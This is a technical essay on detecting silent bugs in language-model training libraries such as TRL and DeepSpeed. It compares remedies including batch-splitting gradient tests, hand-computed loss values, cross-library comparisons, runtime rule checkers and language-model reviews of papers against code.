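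### TRL's paper index and version numbers

In the paper index, Hugging Face pairs each method with a TRL configuration meant to reproduce it. Many settings have a comment citing the paper section they come from. The DAPO entry, for example, cites section 4.1 for its clipping limits and includes a warning that TRL doesn't support dynamic sampling, one of DAPO's five components.

The entry for DeepSeekMath shows why such a page is useful, because its settings for "GRPO as published" differ substantially from TRL's defaults. According to Hugging Face, the paper doesn't specify the hyperparameters, so the entry uses those from the later DeepSeek-R1 paper and includes a comment saying so. The entry selects the original per-response averaging, a beta of 0.001 and an epsilon of 10. With that epsilon, clipping takes effect on a token in a good response only after its probability has risen to 11 times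 its starting value, compared with 1.2 times under TRL's default.

The index is also documentation, and it has the same weaknesses. The Dr. GRPO entry sets `loss_type="dr_grpo"` but not `scale_rewards=False`. Unless the default has changed since June 2026, anyone who copies the entry gets only one of the method's two changes, even though the entry is labeled as the paper's setting. In the entry for Lite PPO, a simplified PPO recipe, Hugging Face uses the `dapo` loss and warns that this loss isn't averaged over the accumulated batch. That seems to conflict with the GRPO trainer's page, where `dapo` divides by the token count of the whole batch. A test that splits a batch in different ways would show which description is right.

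TRL's version numbers offer only partial protection because the promise of stability doesn't cover every trainer. In the version 1.0 announcement, Hugging Face lists the trainers for SFT, DPO, reward models, GRPO and a related RL method called RLOO as stable, along with their close variants. Others, such as KTO and ORPO, are experimental and come with no such promise. Anyone comparing DPO with KTO in TRL is therefore using stable code for one and experimental code for the other.

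Hugging Face lists "a shifted default" and renamed arguments among the changes that had caused trouble for projects built on TRL, but its announcement doesn't promise to keep defaults fixed until the next major version. The default for the KL correction seems to have changed already, between June and October 2026.

Semantic versioning also doesn't flag every change to training results, because a bug fix that leaves the interface alone only needs a change to the last number of the version. The IPO fix, which changed what a given beta meant, came out in such a release.

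### Splitting a batch in different ways

The same batch must give the same gradient however the library splits it, and checking this needs no outside reference. The averaging and offloading faults both break this rule. The following test, with four micro-batches and a single weight, finds both.

| Micro-batch | Response tokens | Gradient per token | Summed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
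| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The summed gradient is 20 over 10 tokens, so the correct result is 2.0. Averaging the four means gives 2.5. Keeping only the first and last micro-batches, as DeepSpeed's offloading code did, gives 0.8.

Small changes to the test would hide the faults. If every micro-batch had two tokens, the mean of means would equal the true mean. With two micro-batches instead of four, the offloading code would not lose any gradient. A test of the loss function alone would also miss the offloading fault, because the gradient is lost after the loss is computed. The test has to run with DeepSpeed and offloading enabled. It also has to run for at least two updates, because an earlier fault in the same code made the first update behave differently from the rest.

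The check should also compare gradients or use plain gradient descent. Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, so its first update would move the weight by almost the same amount for 2.0, 2.5 and 0.8.

Real gradients also contain rounding errors, so the test needs a tolerance. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plumbline*, describe a validation system that Amazon uses for language model training. One of its checks compares a gradient $g$ with a reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$ for each part of the model, and fails if

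$$\frac{\lVert g - g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert} > 4\max(F_1, F_2).$$

Here $F_1$ is the difference between two identical runs, and $F_2$ is the difference between the reference at low and high numerical precision. The error was at most 3.44 times the larger of these two noise levels in runs without a known defect, and at least 4.35 times in runs that failed because of one. The threshold of 4 only narrowly separates the two groups, and the 4.35 figure excludes any defects that the check missed.

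A batch-splitting test can avoid most of the difficulty of telling a fault from rounding error by using a tiny model and 64-bit numbers, which make the rounding error negligible. In the Unsloth experiment of 2024, the averaging fault moved the trained weights only 2.9 to 4.2 times as far as rounding did. Those figures are for trained weights, not single gradients, but they suggest that a loose tolerance could easily hide a real fault.

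### Checking a loss against a value worked out by hand

Batch splitting can't catch a loss that is wrong in the same way for every split. Someone has to work out the correct loss to catch that error.

A test for IPO could use a preferred response of two tokens, each with a log-probability 0.1 higher under the policy than under the reference model, and a rejected response of four tokens, each 0.1 lower. With beta at 0.5, the target margin is 1. Averaging over tokens gives a margin of 0.2, so the loss should be 0.64. TRL's first version summed over tokens instead, which gives a margin of 0.6, so it would have returned 0.16. The test has to start from the individual tokens because the line that computed the IPO loss was correct for its inputs.

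But in December 2023, a developer who followed the IPO paper literally would have computed 0.16 by hand, and the test would have passed even though the loss was wrong. A hand-computed value can catch mistakes in the code, but it catches mistakes about the method only if the person who computed it understands the method better than the person who wrote the code.

The KL gradient needs a slightly different test. With only two possible responses, the test can compute the gradient for each and compare their probability-weighted average with the derivative of the exact divergence. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct gradient is 0.198, but GRPO's usual penalty gives 0.400. With two-token responses, the test would also show that the token-by-token penalty ignores a token's effect on later ones.

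For GRPO's averaging rules, a test like this can confirm that each option computes the rule it names, but not which rule "GRPO" refers to in a given paper.

### A second implementation

When the correct result is unknown, another library's result can serve as a reference. Limozin and colleagues confirmed both SFT faults by comparing OpenRLHF with verl, and they recommend such comparisons for empirical results in general.

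Tran and Dang (2026), in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, take the idea further. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on medical exam questions with PyTorch and again with numbat, an independent library written in the language Zig. One shared specification fixed the settings, and it took precedence wherever a library's default differed. They compared the two in four stages:

1. the arithmetic, including the loss of the untrained model
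2. the weights after loading
3. the exact tokens of each training example
4. the loss throughout training

The order makes faults easier to locate, because a disagreement at an early stage explains the later ones. Both libraries computed a loss of 3.672389 for the untrained model, and their losses on held-out data differed by an average of 0.134 percent over the run.

The comparison exposed 17 faults, five of which had caused visible failures. A mismatch in text formatting had the largest effect on the model. It changed the held-out loss by 0.15, about 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. Qwen3's template starts the final answer with an empty reasoning block, which is easy to leave out.

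Tran and Dang also warn against treating the number of agreeing implementations as evidence of correctness. They ran numbat from six programming languages, but all six shared the same arithmetic, so their agreement is no evidence that the arithmetic is right. Alignment libraries have the same problem because several take code from TRL. The wrong KL gradient and the averaging fault each appeared in more than one of them.

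Wen and colleagues avoid this by choosing references that the tested code didn't produce, such as the official release of a model or a separate high-precision calculation. In September and October 2026, Amazon's system tested five models in three training frameworks and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with a reference were the first to find 29 of the silent problems. Checks on whole runs, which look for crashes and instability, found only one.

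In one of these problems, loading OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b swapped the rows and columns of a matrix in each expert sub-network. The matrices are square, so their shapes still matched. Training began with a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss fell and the run passed its stability checks.

The system would probably have caught both gradient accumulation faults. It recomputes the average loss over all micro-batches and GPUs, and it compares gradients under each supported setting. It would have caught the offloading fault only if one of those settings combined offloading with at least three micro-batches. Its loss check covers the cross-entropy of SFT, so it wouldn't have helped with IPO or the KL penalty.

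*TTrace* (2025) compares the intermediate results of a distributed run with those of a trusted one, and users need to change fewer than ten lines of their code to use it. It found 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM. In one of the faulty runs, the loss and gradient norm were close to the correct values for many steps.

### Rules checked during training

Some checks run during training. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents TrainCheck, which infers rules from example programs assumed to be correct. Typical rules are that an optimiser step must change the model's weights and that certain layers must stay identical on every GPU. TrainCheck then monitors a new run and reports any rule the run breaks.

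The second rule would have helped with BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained in 2022. A DeepSpeed fault let copies of some layers drift apart on different GPUs, and the developers took ten days to notice. TrainCheck learned the rule from a run on two GPUs and detected a reproduction of the fault in the third training step.

Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 silent errors from public reports. TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one step of their first effect. Detectors that look for spikes, stalls and anomalies in measurements such as loss found two of the 20. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown faults, five of them in DeepSpeed.

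TrainCheck would probably have missed all the faults in the five cases. To save time, it records a hash of each tensor, which shows whether the numbers changed but not what they are. Under the averaging fault, every function runs in the right order and every weight changes, but by the wrong amount. In one of the two errors that TrainCheck missed, which involved gradient accumulation, a trainer had miscalculated the total number of steps. TrainCheck doesn't track ordinary Python numbers, so it would also miss a wrong token count. The offloading fault left a buffer in main memory unchanged, but TrainCheck tracks only the model and the optimiser. If the example programs had used the faulty DeepSpeed code, TrainCheck would have learned the fault as normal behaviour.

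Rules written for a specific method can be more effective. A library can require every response token in an SFT update to have the same weight, which would catch the averaging fault. NeMo-RL already logs the ratio between the probabilities computed by the inference and training programs, which exposes the mismatch between them.

Hugging Face plans to add automatic warnings to TRL, for instance when the rewards in a group are almost identical or when many ratios fall outside the clipping range. These would help users with poor settings, but they wouldn't detect a wrong loss. The clipping warning could also never appear in a default run, because with one update per batch of rollouts the ratio is always 1.

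### Language models that compare papers with code

A language model can read a paper and its code together and list the differences. The best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested missed more than half of the real discrepancies, though what they reported was usually correct. The check is worth running because a reported difference probably deserves attention, but an empty report is little evidence that the paper and code match.

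*Dude* (2026) divides the work among several agents. Some start from the paper and look for each described step in the code, and others start from the code and look for important steps that the paper leaves out. The second direction matters because the models tested by Baumgärtner and Gurevych did worst on omissions. An agent then removes differences that are trivial for that paper. Reduced numerical precision, for example, matters in a paper on model compression but usually not in one on a new type of attention.

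Even a perfect comparison of the code with the paper would have missed some of the faults. TRL's first IPO loss matched the paper, and so did the KL formula. The offloading fault was in DeepSpeed, which neither an SFT paper nor the library's own code describes. A current model could probably find the KL error if someone asked it to check the gradient, but nobody seems to have measured how well models perform such checks on training libraries.

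There is a little evidence on how well models catch problems when they read code without a paper. A coding agent preparing Amazon's tests noticed 4 of the 61 problems, including the swapped matrices, before any other check found them.

### Coverage and cost

The table applies each remedy to the faults in the five cases, two of which have two faults each. "Ref" means the check needs a correct value or a trustworthy run to compare with. Most entries are judgements based on how the checks work. There is direct evidence for batch splitting, which exposed the averaging fault in 2024, and for the comparison of OpenRLHF with verl.

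| Remedy | IPO sum | SFT averaging | Lost gradients | GRPO averaging rule | Engine mismatch | KL gradient | Changed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict schema | No | No | No | No | No | No | Renames only |
| Documentation check | No | No | No | No | No | No | Outdated defaults |
| Saved configuration | No | No | No | Ref | No | No | Ref |
| Batch splitting | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
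| Hand-computed value | Ref | Ref | Ref | Ref | No | Ref | Ref |
| Second library | No | Ref | Ref | Ref | No | No | Ref |
| Learned runtime rules | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Method-specific runtime rules | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Language model with paper | No | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | No | No | No |

For the comparison with a second library, "No" means that the obvious libraries to compare against had the same fault or had copied the code. For changed options, the previous release of the same library can serve as the second library.

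Batch splitting is the most useful check for the effort it takes. It runs in seconds on a tiny model and requires no knowledge of the method. Covering DeepSpeed's many settings is expensive because every round of tests needs GPUs. Maintainers pay for this and also do the work on schemas and documentation checks. Strict schemas take users some time too, because old configuration files stop loading.

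Computing expected values by hand takes a lot of expertise but very little computing power. A method's inventor is the natural person to do it, and could publish a small worked example with token probabilities and the expected loss and gradient. This would take an afternoon, and every library could use it. For IPO, writing the example would also have required choosing between summing and averaging before anyone trained a model.

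Saving configurations takes almost no time or computing, but comparing libraries can take a lot of both. Tran and Dang's two main runs would have taken about eighty hours on consumer graphics cards if run one after the other. TrainCheck usually slows training by less than 2 percent, but it took up to 38 hours to learn its rules, and someone has to read its reports. In one case it listed 100 broken rules, 52 of which pointed to the real fault.

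Most academic groups lack the resources for a system like Amazon's, which validated training configurations that use up to 16 machines with eight GPUs each and relies on a person to confirm every problem. Wen and colleagues plan to release the software, so other groups wouldn't have to develop their own, but they would still need the computing power. Of the 61 problems, 27 were in packages that the tested frameworks depend on, so even a careful framework developer can't prevent them all.

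At present, whoever happens to notice something wrong often has to investigate it. Limozin's comparison of OpenRLHF with verl, done for a master's thesis, took 15 training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.
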